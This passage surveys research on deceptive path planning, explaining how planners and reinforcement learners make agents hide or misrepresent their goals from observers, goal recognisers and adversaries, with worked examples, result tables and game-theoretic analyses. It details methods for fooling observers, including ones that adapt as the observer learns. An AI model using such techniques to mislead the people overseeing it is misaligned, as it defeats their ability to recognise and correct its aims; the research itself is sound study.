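An agent might also want to hide which parcels it is delivering or what it is building. In *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2023) extend deceptive planning to such tasks. They describe the world as a list of facts, such as "the parcel is in the truck". Each action requires certain facts to be true and changes others, and a goal is a set of facts that the agent wants to make true.

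Price and colleagues, who include Masters, also changed the definition of deception. They call an action truthful if at least one optimal plan for the true goal, starting from the current situation, begins with it. All other actions are deceptive. This definition needs no model of the observer, but it no longer counts ambiguity as deception. A step that is equally efficient for the true goal and a decoy was deceptive under the 2017 definition. Price and colleagues consider it truthful because an observer who still considers the true goal possible has not, in their view, been deceived.

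Their baseline method first achieves the decoy goal closest to the true goal, then the true goal. They compare it with twelve other methods based on three kinds of intermediate step.

A landmark is something that every successful plan for a goal must achieve at some point. In one example, a robot must collect four keys to reach its goal, so each key is a landmark. A decoy goal requires three of the same keys. The shortest plan takes 24 actions. If the robot achieves the decoy goal first, it needs 48 actions, 14 of them deceptive. If it collects only the three shared keys before turning to the rest of its task, it needs 30 actions, 4 of them deceptive.

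A centroid is a state from which the average cost of reaching the possible goals is lowest, and a minimum covering state is one from which the highest of those costs is lowest. In a small grid with three goals, the centroid is 1, 3 and 5 steps from them, while the minimum covering state is 3 steps from each. An agent that goes to either state first can start the same way whatever its goal. It can also leave the true goal out of the calculation, which draws attention towards the decoy goals.

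To compare plans, Price and colleagues divide the proportion of a plan's actions that are deceptive by the proportion of its cost that is extra. The 48-action plan scores 0.58 (0.29 divided by 0.5) and the 30-action plan scores 0.67, so the shorter plan is more deceptive relative to its extra cost.

On an ordinary grid, every plan with at least one deceptive step scores exactly 0.5, so the score can't distinguish between them. Each step away from the goal adds two to the total cost, one for the step itself and one for making up the lost ground. This probably explains why three methods tied for first in the grid tests with 0.50. The paper gives 0.8 for one grid plan, but its other figures imply that one in eight of the plan's actions is deceptive and a quarter of its cost is extra, which gives 0.5.

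The tests against goal recognisers are more informative. Price and colleagues used ten problems with three possible goals in each of three settings: a grid with locked cells, a task of stacking lettered blocks, and a logistics task with trucks and aircraft. The table gives the average cost of a plan and the share of the plan during which the stronger of two recognisers did not rank the true goal first. The last two methods consider only the true goal and the goal closest to the start.

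| Method | Grid: cost | Grid: fooled | Blocks: cost | Blocks: fooled | Logistics: cost | Logistics: fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan | 6.8 | 31% | 8.0 | 33% | 13.7 | 40% |
| Decoy first | 14.0 | 83% | 17.7 | 79% | 21.3 | 91% |
| Decoy with most shared landmarks first | 15.6 | 85% | 21.9 | 79% | 22.3 | 91% |
| Through a centroid | 6.8 | 31% | 10.4 | 32% | 18.4 | 56% |
| Through a minimum covering state | 8.2 | 75% | 12.0 | 41% | 16.0 | 54% |

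Visiting a decoy first was hard to beat, and choosing the decoy by its landmarks made little difference. However, the detour roughly doubled the plan's cost in two of the three settings. Price and colleagues recommend centroids and minimum covering states for very long plans, where that increase would be impractical, though these can be slow to find. In the logistics task, planning through a centroid took 150 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for the landmark method in the table.

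The minimum covering state on the grid gave the best trade-off in the table, fooling the recogniser for 75% of the plan at only a fifth more than the lowest cost. Yet its deception score was 0.10. If each plan with a deceptive step scores 0.5, an average of 0.10 over ten problems means that about eight of the plans had no deceptive steps and no extra cost. Most of the benefit apparently came from choosing the most ambiguous of several equally short routes. The new definition doesn't count this as deception, but it would still help keep an agent's goal private.

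### Changing the environment to expose goals

The observer may be able to change the environment instead of getting better at inferring goals. In *Goal Recognition Design* (2014), Keren, Gal and Karpas studied how to modify an environment so that any agent in it reveals its goal as early as possible. They sought to minimize worst-case distinctiveness, the greatest number of steps an agent can take along an optimal path before its goal becomes clear.

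In one example from Keren and colleagues, an agent has one goal to its left and one to its right, and it can walk four steps straight ahead without lengthening its route to either. Blocking one move forces it to turn at once, which reduces the worst-case distinctiveness from 4 to 0. They also gave a method for calculating the best set of actions to remove.

Worst-case distinctiveness resembles the last deceptive point, but it is a property of the environment rather than of one path, and it is measured in steps rather than progress. It has no upper limit if the agent can take any path, because the agent could put off revealing its goal forever. Keren and colleagues later dealt with this by setting a fixed limit on the agent's detours.

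Researchers have since studied more kinds of changes to the environment and more reasons for making them. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) considers opening blocked cells as well as closing open ones, and uses a grid and a cooking game designed for people and AI systems to play together. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) includes the opposite aim, goal privacy, where the designer makes goals harder to recognise.

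Masters and Sardina point out that making goals easier to recognise can also help a deceiver. Before the change in the example with two goals, an observer might learn nothing from an agent's first four steps. After the change, a first step to the left convinces a naive observer that the agent wants the goal on the left. An agent that wants the goal on the right, and can accept a longer route, can now mislead the observer from its first move.

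## How is deception planned when outcomes are uncertain or the world is unknown?

Masters and Sardina's planner assumes that every move takes the agent where it meant to go, but gusty wind can push a drone off course. The planner also needs a complete map, which a robot in an unfamiliar building doesn't have.

In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), Savas, Verginis and Topcu account for unreliable moves by planning a policy in a Markov decision process, so a drone has a next move wherever the wind blows it.

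### An observer who tolerates some waste

The planner has to predict what an observer will believe when the agent is in each state. Savas and colleagues model the observer by how likely it considers each goal at the start, what penalty it thinks each move carries for the agent, and how efficient it expects the agent to be, which they represent with a number, α. When α is close to zero, the observer expects the agent to take only the routes with the lowest total penalty. As α grows, it expects the agent to wander more.

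Formally, the observer expects an agent with a given goal to minimise its expected cost minus α times the entropy of its actions, which measures how random they are. If the agent started at S and is now at Q, the probability the observer gives to goal G is:

P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp((V_G(Q) − V_G(S)) / α)

Here V_G(Q) is a value, not a cost, and is higher the better Q is as a place from which to reach G. It takes every route into account, with cheaper routes counting for more. Dragan and colleagues' formula for the robot arm has the same form but counts only the cheapest route. (The published version of this formula omits the division by α, although the derivation requires it.)

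For the robot arm, raising α brings the probabilities of the decoy and the true goal closer together. Without α, the decoy was e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the true goal when the hand was out on the decoy's side. With α in the formula, the factor becomes roughly e^(4/α), which is about 55 if α is 1, 2.7 if α is 4, and 1.1 if α is 40.

An observer with a very large α learns almost nothing from the agent's movements, so the agent cannot use them to mislead it. In a test grid where each move cost 10, when α was 1 or less, the agent only had to avoid the cells that a perfectly efficient agent would use. At 5 or 6, it had to move closer to the decoy. At 20 or more, the planner sent it to its goal by a shortest route, because a detour would have achieved nothing. Such an observer poses little threat anyway, since it has little idea where the agent is going.

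### Putting a price on each state

Savas and colleagues next give every state a cost, which is low where the observer would believe what the agent wants it to believe. For exaggeration, the cost is 1 plus the probability of the true goal minus the probability of the most likely decoy. For ambiguity, the planner takes the difference in probability between each goal and every other goal and adds them all up, so each pair counts twice. With one true goal and two decoys, the costs work out like this:

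| Probability of true goal | Probability of decoy A | Probability of decoy B | Exaggeration cost | Ambiguity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

An exaggerating agent does best when the observer is certain that decoy A is its real goal, but by this measure that is the worst outcome for an ambiguous agent.

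These costs add up with every move, so a longer route is worthwhile only if it runs through lower-cost states, unlike in Xu and colleagues' method. A designer who wants longer detours can discount the costs of states far from the start. With a discount factor of 0.8 per move, a state ten moves away counts for only 11% of its full cost. In the test grid with this discount and α at 6, the agent went all the way to the decoy before its true goal, the simplest of Masters and Sardina's strategies.

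### Finding the best policy

The best policy has the lowest expected total cost among those that maximise the agent's chance of reaching the true goal. Savas and colleagues find it by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns. Standard solvers can find the best solution overall, not just one that is better than similar solutions.

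The unknowns are the values x(s, a), the number of times the agent can expect to be in state s and take action a. The objective is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its state's cost. The constraints require the agent to leave each state as often as it enters it, counting the start as one entry, and to reach the true goal with the highest possible probability.

The solution directly gives a policy. If the expected number of left turns at a junction is 0.3 and the expected number of right turns is 0.1, the agent should turn left with probability 0.75 each time it is there.

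A state where the observer is certain that the agent is heading for a decoy has an exaggeration cost of zero, so the agent could stay there for a long time without raising the total cost. To prevent this, the planner solves a second linear program to find the policy with the fewest moves among those with the minimum total cost.

Like the earlier methods, this one assumes the observer doesn't remember the agent's route. If the observer remembered that the agent had driven past a decoy without stopping, the penalty for being in a given state could depend on how the agent got there. The planner would then have to treat each combination of place and history as a separate state, and the linear program could become enormous.

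### Tests with people and a drive through Manhattan

Savas and colleagues ran two online studies of exaggerated routes. In the first, 320 people each saw part of one route across a nine-by-nine grid with obstacles and two possible goals. The route came from the linear program, Dragan and colleagues' method, Masters and Sardina's strategy of visiting a decoy first, or a shortest-path planner. It stopped after 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of its length, and the viewer guessed the goal and rated their confidence.

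The linear program's route led to wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as Dragan and colleagues' method. Visiting the decoy first also did significantly better than both the shortest path and Dragan and colleagues' method (p < 0.001 for each comparison). Dragan and colleagues' method improves a path in small steps, so it can miss a much better route on the other side of an obstacle. Here, its route revealed the goal after the first quarter.

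The degrees of freedom published for this study match the design of the second study, which had 240 people and three methods, whereas this study had 320 people and four methods. At least some of the figures may therefore belong to a different analysis.

The second study used four possible goals and left out the separate shortest-path condition. The decoy nearest the true goal lay on the shortest path, so visiting it first added no detour. The linear program's route misled significantly more people than this strategy did (p < 0.001). The comparison isn't very demanding, but it shows the risk of choosing a decoy without predicting what the observer will infer.

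The linear program did not significantly outperform Dragan and colleagues' method on people's first guesses or their confidence. But when people also named the second most likely goal, the linear program's route kept the true goal out of both guesses more often (p < 0.001). This would matter against an enemy with enough forces to guard two places.

Each viewer watched a fixed route, and in the first study every move was certain to succeed. The studies therefore compare ways of choosing a route and don't test how well a policy deceives when moves fail.

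In an example computed on the streets of Manhattan, Savas and colleagues used speed data from Uber and treated the travel time on each street as random. Each state combined a location with the time elapsed, in half-minute steps, so they could require the agent to arrive by a deadline with a probability of at least 0.8. With a deadline of 30 minutes, the agent took a shortest route because it had no time to deceive. With 40 minutes, it crossed to the other side of the road network and headed for the decoy before turning to its true goal.

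*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) uses expected visits to hide something broader, the reward function that a team of agents is pursuing. The observer uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from recorded behaviour. The inference depends on how often the agents visit each state, which the planner controls. A deception term added to the planner's objective can be designed to lead the observer to any wrong conclusion, to lead it to a particular one, or to make the truth and a falsehood look equally plausible. In simulations of a network defence problem, all three versions misled the observer while the team kept at least 98% of the reward it could have earned without deception.

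### Building a deceiver from honest learners

All of these planners need to know how likely each move is to lead to each outcome. An agent without that knowledge can use reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and gradually learns from the rewards which ones work well. Many such agents learn a Q-function, an estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards.

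Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, train one Q-function for the true goal and another for each decoy, each as if the agent really wanted to go there. Their "ambiguity model" combines them to choose each move:

1. It discards actions that make no progress towards the true goal.
2. For each remaining action, it calculates how far the agent's behaviour, including that action, would fall short of the best behaviour for each goal.
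3. It converts the shortfalls into the probabilities an observer would give the goals, with each goal's probability proportional to exp(−shortfall).
4. It picks the action that leaves those probabilities with the highest entropy, so that the observer is as uncertain as possible.

Suppose one action would bring the shortfalls for three goals to 0, 1 and 3, and another would bring them to 1, 1 and 2. The probabilities would be 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035 after the first action, with an entropy of 1.03 bits. After the other they would be 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155, with an entropy of 1.47 bits, so the agent takes that one. (The published formula asks for the lowest entropy, but the surrounding text makes clear that it should be the highest.)

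When every move takes the same effort whatever the goal, the shortfall is essentially the wasted effort that Dragan and colleagues' observer counts, so the observer is again the naive one. The model also drops a decoy from the calculation once heading for it would no longer make sense. Without this step, the agent zigzagged as it tried to keep every goal equally plausible.

Liu and colleagues' other method, the "irrationality model", mixes honest behaviour with actions that make little sense for any goal. They tested both methods on 40 path-planning problems and ten maps from the game Pac-Man. Averaged over the route, the strongest decoy trailed the true goal in a naive observer's estimate by 0.24 for an honest agent, 0.16 for the ambiguity model, and 0.13 and 0.009 for the irrationality model at a lower and a higher setting.

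All four figures are negative, so on average the observer still ranked the true goal first, even when the agent was deceiving it. The higher setting of the irrationality model nearly removed the true goal's lead, but its routes were longer than the ambiguity model's, and some were more than four times as long as the honest ones.

Liu and colleagues also recruited 69 people and warned them that the agent might try to hide its destination. After a quarter of the route, the participants' guesses were close to random even when the agent was honest. After three-quarters of the route, with three possible goals, they identified the goal slightly more often against the ambiguity model than against the honest agent. The difference was less than three percentage points, and Liu and colleagues attributed it to noise. The deceptive methods worked better with five goals. The warning seems to have made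 people distrust honest movement, because early in the route they tended to favour a decoy even when the agent was heading straight for its goal.

### Learning along the deceptive route

For the path-planning problems, Liu and colleagues used value iteration to calculate the Q-functions, which requires the outcome probabilities. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, replaced this step with learning by trial and error and found that the ambiguity model then performed badly. A learner training honestly for one goal spends most of its time on the direct routes to it. A deceptive route runs through the places in between, where the learner has little experience and its Q-function is inaccurate. The agent could make moves that neither deceived anyone nor brought it closer to its goal, and sometimes it never reached the goal.

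Lewis and Miller's alternative trains all the learners together while the agent behaves deceptively. At each step, every learner proposes an action for its own goal. The agent discards proposals that don't serve the true goal well enough, then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that would keep the observer uncertain. All the learners learn from the result, whichever of them proposed the action. The choice is very random early in training, when the Q-functions are unreliable, and becomes less random later. Because the agent compares only a few proposals, the method can also work with continuous actions, such as moving in any direction at any speed.

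The new agent reached its goal at 1.1 times the lowest possible cost, compared with 1.6 times for the ambiguity model trained by trial and error. It hid the goal about as well as an ambiguity model that knew the outcome probabilities.

In a harder test, a simulated pirate guessed the agent's goal and tried to get there first. On the grid maps, the pirate caught an honest agent in 64.5% of runs and Lewis and Miller's agent in 54.0%, so the deceptive agent escaped in only about one more run in ten. The pirate caught the ambiguity model in 57.1% of runs when the model had the outcome probabilities. When the model had learned by trial and error, the pirate caught it in 79.5% of runs, more often than it caught the honest agent.

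Lewis and Miller found two reasons for the small gain. Some detours made the pirate less confident without changing its mind, so the agent lost time and the pirate kept coming. Other detours convinced the pirate that the agent was going to a decoy, but the decoy lay on the pirate's way to the true goal. Their agent cannot avoid this mistake because its calculations don't include the pirate's position. It also has no defence against an observer that learns. In a later test by Cao and colleagues, both this method and the ambiguity model lost their deceptive effect over 400 rounds with such an observer.

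### Deceiving on an unfamiliar map

Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024), in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, point out that these earlier methods learn a policy for one problem that does not carry over to others. Retraining for each new map would be slow, since Lewis and Miller's agents trained for 2.4 to 3 million steps. Fatemi and colleagues aimed to train a policy once and use it anywhere.

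Their agent considers only the places within four moves of it. Its inputs for each place are the distances to the true goal and to the decoy, whether the agent has already been there, and how much time remains. A graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring places on a map, uses these inputs to choose a move. The network can handle a map of any size because it processes only the agent's surroundings.

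During training, Fatemi and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for running out of time. The agent also earned a deception bonus at each new place it visited, but lost these bonuses if it didn't reach the goal in time. For exaggeration, the bonus was the probability that Savas and colleagues' observer model assigned to the decoy minus the probability it assigned to the true goal. For ambiguity, Savas and colleagues' cost function gave too weak a signal far from the goals, so Fatemi and colleagues used a bonus that was highest where the agent was equally far from the decoy and the true goal.

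An agent that is equally far from two goals can still have made more progress towards one of them. The convoy in Masters and Sardina's problem started 10 km from its true destination and 12 km from the decoy. At a point 6 km from each, it would have come 4 km closer to the true destination and 6 km closer to the decoy, so a naive observer would favour the decoy. An agent that collects the full ambiguity bonus may therefore be exaggerating.

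Fatemi and colleagues trained their policies on six small grids, three of 8 by 8 cells and three of 16 by 16, with random starts, goals and time limits. They then ran the policies on new, larger grids without further training. On every route they show, the exaggerating agent passed the decoy first, and the ambiguous agent delayed committing to a goal for as long as it could. The same policies also steered an agent through a simulated forest where it could move in any direction between the trees.

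The time limit controls how deceptive the agent is. With no time to spare, it takes the shortest path, and its detours grow as the limit allows 30, 60 or 90 extra steps. The designer can also move the decoy halfway through a journey. The agent then sometimes follows an S-shaped path, first towards the old decoy and then the new one.

This is good but limited evidence that learned deception can carry over to new places. Fatemi and colleagues chose the starts and goals on the new grids by hand to illustrate the agent's deception, and the evidence from those grids is mainly pictures of routes. They used only one decoy at a time. On the grids, they also measured distances to the goals along actual paths, which requires knowing the whole map. The forest was a fairer test of local vision because the agent used straight-line distances there.

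### What the designer still decides

All three systems are examples of deception by design, because none of the agents discovered deception for itself. Liu and colleagues, like Lewis and Miller, rewarded each learner only for pursuing its own goal, so none of the learners was deceptive. The deception comes entirely from the rule that chooses among their actions, and without it the agent would follow the learner for the true goal. Fatemi and colleagues instead built the deception into the reward, as a bonus for behaviour they had defined in advance as deceptive. Through training, their agent learned how to earn that bonus on maps of different shapes.

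A learned policy can still do things its designer didn't intend. Fatemi and colleagues gave the bonus only on the first visit to each place, so that the agent wouldn't drive in circles to collect it. With plenty of time left, their ambiguous agent added small wrinkles to its path and reached the goal exactly at the time limit. They suggest the wrinkles may come from training an agent to maximise its reward.

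### Replanning every few steps

The planner by Fang and colleagues needs no training and chooses its route one short stretch at a time. In most of their examples, it looks three steps ahead and picks a sequence of moves with probability proportional to exp(−λ × cost). With a high λ, it nearly always takes the lowest-cost sequence, while a low λ makes its routes vary.

The designer sets the timetable for the deception, so the agent doesn't work out for itself when to stop pretending. In one test on a 375 by 375 grid, Fang and colleagues at first rewarded the agent only for approaching its true goal. After 40 steps they switched the reward to approaching the decoy, and 300 steps later they switched it back. In some runs they also made the change gradual.

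An agent that replans frequently can handle a moving decoy. When Fang and colleagues moved the decoy down one side of the map, the exaggerating agent bent its route to follow it, and the ambiguous agent kept to the shifting line midway between the two goals. A planner that plans the whole route in advance would have to start again each time the decoy moved.

Looking only three moves ahead could produce a poor route overall, so Fang and colleagues compared their planner with Savas and colleagues' linear program, using one of the test grids from that work. With λ at 12, the planner's routes stayed close to the linear program's route, and with λ at 4 they spread out around it. The comparison shows that a planner that looks only a few moves ahead can follow the best route on a simple grid, but Fang and colleagues tuned the weights and the timetable for this test, and the planner might not find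 such a route without that tuning.

The planner can also choose moves for several agents together, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of agents. With four possible moves and three steps to plan, one agent has 64 possible sequences, two agents have 4,096 joint plans, and four have almost 17 million. If the agents' costs don't depend on one another, each can plan alone, and four agents need to consider only 256 sequences in total. Fang and colleagues suggest linking only those agents that need to coordinate, or examining only the most promising plans.

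In one simulation, two agents shared a budget of 1,500 units, of which they could use 450 for deception. When one agent used four times as much of the budget as the other to move the same distance, the agent that used less made the larger detours. In another simulation, two pairs of robots each carried a rigid bar through a doorway. One pair went directly to door A, while the other headed for door A before turning to door B.

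The last example is a volleyball attack in which three runners should threaten one side of the net (the false side) and a fourth should keep the other side (the true side) open for the real shot. The planner adds a penalty of 12 × (runners on the false side − 3)² + 12 × (runners on the true side − 1)². The penalty is zero for the intended split and 24 for two runners on each side. No runner has a fixed role, so the one who stays on the true side can change from one attack to the next. The simulated runners usually formed the intended split, but the planner's objective doesn't represent the blockers they were supposed to fool.

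## What happens when the observer learns, intervenes or expects to be deceived?

If a robot always feints towards the decoy, an observer who knows the habit can work out the true goal from the feint. Similarly, volleyball blockers stop jumping for a fake they have seen several times.

Suppose a robot's true goal is equally likely to be either of two locations, and a defender can post one guard a minute at either one. The direct route to the true goal takes 10 minutes. The robot can instead head for the other location, the decoy, for 6 minutes, which leaves it 8 minutes from its true goal. On either route, the true goal is obvious after 6 minutes, and the defender sends all later guards there. The table gives the number of guards at the true goal when the robot arrives, which the robot tries to minimize.

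| | Defender believes the robot's opening | Defender disbelieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes direct | 10 | 4 |
| Robot feints | 8 | 14 |

A robot that feints meets two fewer guards if the defender believes the feint. But a robot that always feints will meet 14 guards once the defender notices, four more than if it had never tried to deceive.

If the robot feints with probability p, it meets 10 − 2p guards on average when the defender believes it and 4 + 10p when the defender doesn't. These are equal when p is 0.5, and the robot then meets an average of 9 guards whatever the defender does. Dragan and colleagues' game with human viewers led to the same rate of lying, but feints carried no penalty there. Here a feint adds 4 minutes, so the defender should believe the opening five times in six. If a feint added 6 minutes or more, the robot would gain nothing from it, even against a trusting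 defender.

Randomising protects the robot but reduces its gain against an opponent who is easy to fool. Against a defender who always believes the opening, a robot that always feints meets 8 guards instead of 9.

### An observer who becomes suspicious

Some standard goal-recognition methods become more confident when an agent behaves strangely. Masters and Sardina showed this with an agent that walks efficiently towards one of three goals and then repeatedly circles back to the same spot. With one common setting, Ramírez and Geffner's method gave that goal a probability of 42% on the agent's first visit to the spot and 48% on its tenth.

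Their alternative first measures how rational the agent looks. For each goal, the observer divides the cost of the best trip by the cost of the best trip that includes everything the agent has done so far. The highest of these ratios is the rationality measure, so an agent on an optimal path to any goal scores 1. The observer raises this measure to a power, γ, to get β, then makes each goal's probability proportional to exp(−β × wasted effort).

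Suppose an agent has wandered so much that its trip will be at least twice as long as necessary whichever goal it is heading for, and exactly twice as long for one of them. The measure is then 0.5, and if γ is 2, β is 0.25. This observer is then about as hard to convince as Savas and colleagues' observer with α at 4. However, their planner fixes α in advance, whereas β changes as the observer watches.

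With γ at 2, the probability assigned to the circling agent's apparent goal fell from 98% on the first visit to 58% on the second and 34% on the tenth, close to the one-in-three chance of guessing among three goals. On a zigzag path, the older method assigned one goal a probability of 98% and, a few steps later, another goal more than 99%. The new method assigned them 63% and 60% at the same points.

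This observer is still vulnerable to a good feint because it ranks the goals in the same order as before and changes only its confidence in them. A convoy that drives efficiently to a decoy scores 1 all the way there, so the observer becomes fully confident in the wrong destination. In the earlier example, where the detour through the decoy lengthens a 10 km trip to 20 km, the score does not fall to 0.5 until the convoy reaches its true destination. That is too late to stop the convoy, but Masters and Sardina suggest remembering the score for the next time the same agent appears, and perhaps assigning a person to watch that agent.

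An observer can't tell from a low score why the agent is behaving oddly. The agent might be deceptive, drunk, or avoiding a cost that the observer doesn't know about. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a survey, warns that agents that appear irrational may be rational and deceptive.

### Games where deception follows from the payoffs

A suspicious observer also has to decide what to do, and the deceiver has to plan for that decision. *The Eater and the Mover Game* (Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues, 2023) studies a simple version of this problem. A Mover crosses a grid to reach one of two piles of bananas. After each step, an Eater who doesn't know which pile the Mover wants eats one banana from either pile or half a banana from each. The Mover tries to lose as few bananas as possible from its own pile. The Eater prepares for the worst case by maximising the amount it is guaranteed to eat from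 the Mover's pile, whichever that is.

The researchers found an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. The Mover takes a shortest path, starting with all the moves that bring it equally close to both piles. The Eater responds to each of these moves based on how much it could still secure from each pile, and if those amounts are equal, it eats half from each. When a move favours one pile, the Eater eats from that pile.

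Suppose both piles are four rows ahead, one three columns to the left and the other three columns to the right. The Mover goes straight ahead for four steps, losing two bananas from its pile, and then turns and loses three more. It loses five, compared with seven if the Eater had known the Mover's goal from the start.

A feint would make things worse for the Mover. If the Mover first takes one step towards the wrong pile, the Eater will later take half a banana less from the true pile, but the Mover needs an extra step to come back, and the Eater takes a whole banana during that step. In this game, then, the Mover benefits from hiding its true goal but not from showing a false one. This result depends on the Eater's caution, since an Eater that gambled on the likelier pile might be fooled by a feint.

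*Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) replaces the cautious Eater with a defender who acts on beliefs about the attacker's goal and plays for the best average result. The attacker knows which of two goals it must reach, while the defender knows only how likely each one is. After each move, the defender commits resources to one goal and can't move them later. The longer the move, the more it can commit. The attacker tries to minimize the resources at its true goal, and the defender tries to maximize them.

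The solution is a perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which has three requirements:

- The attacker cannot lower its expected cost by changing its strategy.
- Each of the defender's actions is the best one given its beliefs at that moment.
- The defender's beliefs follow from Bayes' rule, applied to the strategy that the attacker is really using.

A naive observer fails the last requirement because it applies Bayes' rule to an efficient agent that doesn't exist.

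In equilibrium, the defender guards the likelier goal with a probability equal to the attacker's new progress towards it divided by the length of the move. Progress is new only if the attacker is now closer to the goal than it has ever been. If the likelier goal is 15 steps away, an attacker heading there will face 15 units of defence on average by any route that avoids the other goal, because its new progress always adds up to 15.

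An attacker that wants the likelier goal therefore neither gains nor loses by taking a detour. Those detours help the attacker when it wants the less likely goal, because they stop the defender from recognising when it does.

Suppose the likelier goal has a probability of 0.6. In 100 games, the attacker wants the less likely goal 40 times, and each time it takes the path that does best against the defender's strategy. It wants the likelier goal 60 times. In 40 of those games it follows the same path for a while before turning off, and in the other 20 it leaves earlier and completes a shortest path. A defender who sees the attacker continue past the early exit knows that half of these 80 games end at each goal, so it can do no better than guess. The probability of continuing is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two probabilities, but its equation and its experiment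 use two-thirds for the longer path.)

The attacker does better by mixing the two paths than by always using either one. If it always took the shortest path to the likelier goal, passing the early exit would prove that it wanted the other goal. If it always continued past that exit, there would still be a 60% chance that it wanted the likelier goal. The defender would therefore guard that goal throughout, and the attacker's detour would give the defender more time to do so.

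### Testing the equilibrium against simpler methods

On a 10 by 10 grid with these probabilities, the defender placed an average of 11.4 units at the true goal when both sides played the equilibrium. A defender who used the naive observer's formula placed an average of 11 against the same attacker. The averages are close because two larger differences largely offset each other. The naive defender placed 8.33 units instead of 15 when the attacker wanted the likelier goal, but 15 instead of about 6 when it wanted the other one.

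Rostobaya and colleagues then generated 20 by 20 grids with obstacles on up to 40% of the cells, with 200 grids for each density. Against the equilibrium defender, the equilibrium attacker did better than one that used Dragan and colleagues' formulas for ambiguity or exaggeration. Ambiguity did better than exaggeration against this defender, which plans for deception. Dragan and colleagues had found the reverse with online viewers who had no reason to expect a trick.

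Being strategic didn't always help the defender. On grids without obstacles, the naive formula led to the same actions as the equilibrium strategy. Obstacles reduced the benefit of deception on average but made it vary more, because some kept the routes to the two goals together for longer and others separated them early.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the defender reasons, because its mixture of paths limits its expected cost whatever the defender does, but it does need the right starting probabilities. If it wanted the likelier goal 80% of the time and in those cases still continued past the early exit with a probability of two-thirds, 73% of the attackers past that exit would want the likelier goal. A defender who knew this would guard that goal and be right most of the time. The method also covers only two goals and moves that never fail.

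The payoffs in both games count only the bananas eaten or the resources placed at the true goal, with no term for deception. The players hide their goals because doing so improves their payoffs. Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Differential Games*, contrast this approach with methods that include the observer's belief in the objective and so make deception the goal. One practical advantage of leaving deception out of the payoffs is that the game also shows when deception isn't worthwhile. From one of the starting points that Rostobaya and colleagues examined, the attacker's best strategy was to go directly to its goal.

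### An observer who can block the route

The defender in these games can fortify a goal but can't obstruct the attacker. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) describes how to plan deceptive paths when the observer can obstruct the agent, for example by putting an obstacle at one of several points.

Their planner first computes the cost of reaching each possible goal after each possible intervention. It assumes that the observer forms beliefs as Savas and colleagues described, then chooses the intervention with the highest expected cost to the agent. The planner can minimise either that expected cost or the cost that the chosen intervention would actually impose on the agent. The first option resembles ambiguity and the second resembles exaggeration. A linear program then finds the policy, as in Savas and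 colleagues' method.

How much the agent must deceive the observer depends on what the observer can do. Suppose two goals are equally far away and the observer can block the road to one of them. Blocking the left road delays an agent going left by 10 minutes, and blocking the right road delays an agent going right by 4 minutes. If the observer gives the left goal a probability of p, it expects a delay of 10p minutes from blocking the left road and 4(1 − p) minutes from blocking the right road. It will block the right road only if p is below about 0.29. An agent going left must therefore convince the observer that it is probably going right. An agent going right only has to leave the observer undecided, because an undecided observer will block the left road.

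Suttle and colleagues tested the planner on two grids. The agent followed its deceptive policy until the observer placed an obstacle, then took the shortest remaining route. They compared the planner with Savas and colleagues' methods, which assume a passive observer, and with a conservative planner that prepares for the worst intervention. The older methods sometimes sent the agent on pointless detours towards goals that the observer could not obstruct.

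The results depended on when the observer acted. Each grid had a "critical deception window" in which the agent's position strongly affected the observer's beliefs and an obstacle strongly affected the agent's costs. This window ran from step 1 to step 5 on the first grid and from step 19 to step 30 on the second. Within it, the new planner generally had lower costs than the older methods and did about as well as the conservative one or better, but the older ambiguity method did better after step 26 on the second grid. Outside the window, the older methods did better on the first grid, and the results on the second were mixed.

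Two hand-designed grids can't show how common such windows are. The observer is also still naive, even though it can act. In the example with two roads, an observer who saw through a feint to the right would block the left road, and the agent would lose 10 minutes on top of the time it spent feinting.

### An observer who learns from earlier encounters

An observer can learn during a single chase. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception*, modelled an evader that hides its intended target and a pursuer that hides how well it can manoeuvre. When the pursuer updated its belief with Bayes' rule, the evader gained much less from giving it a false belief at the start, and in some cases both sides did better than without updating. A clumsy pursuer could sometimes benefit from posing as agile, but an agile one gained nothing from posing as clumsy.

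Over repeated encounters, the deceiver can learn as well. In *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (Ayub, Morales and Banerjee, 2019), a simulated robot adapted its choice of deceptive path to its human opponents and fooled them more effectively than by choosing at random. This fits the payoff table above, where random play is safest but doesn't fully exploit a predictable opponent.

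Cao and colleagues had both the agent and the observer learn. The observer was a neural network first trained on honest routes. In each of 400 rounds, it received the first 40% to 60% of the agent's route and assigned a probability to each of five goals. It then used the whole route and the true goal to update itself.

After each round, the agent received the observer's probabilities and adjusted its policy to make the true goal look less likely and to even out the probabilities. An agent that does only this is always adapting to an observer that has already changed. Cao and colleagues therefore added a second level of learning. Every two rounds, their method also changes the policy from which the next adjustments start, to try to find one that will still work after the observer's next update.

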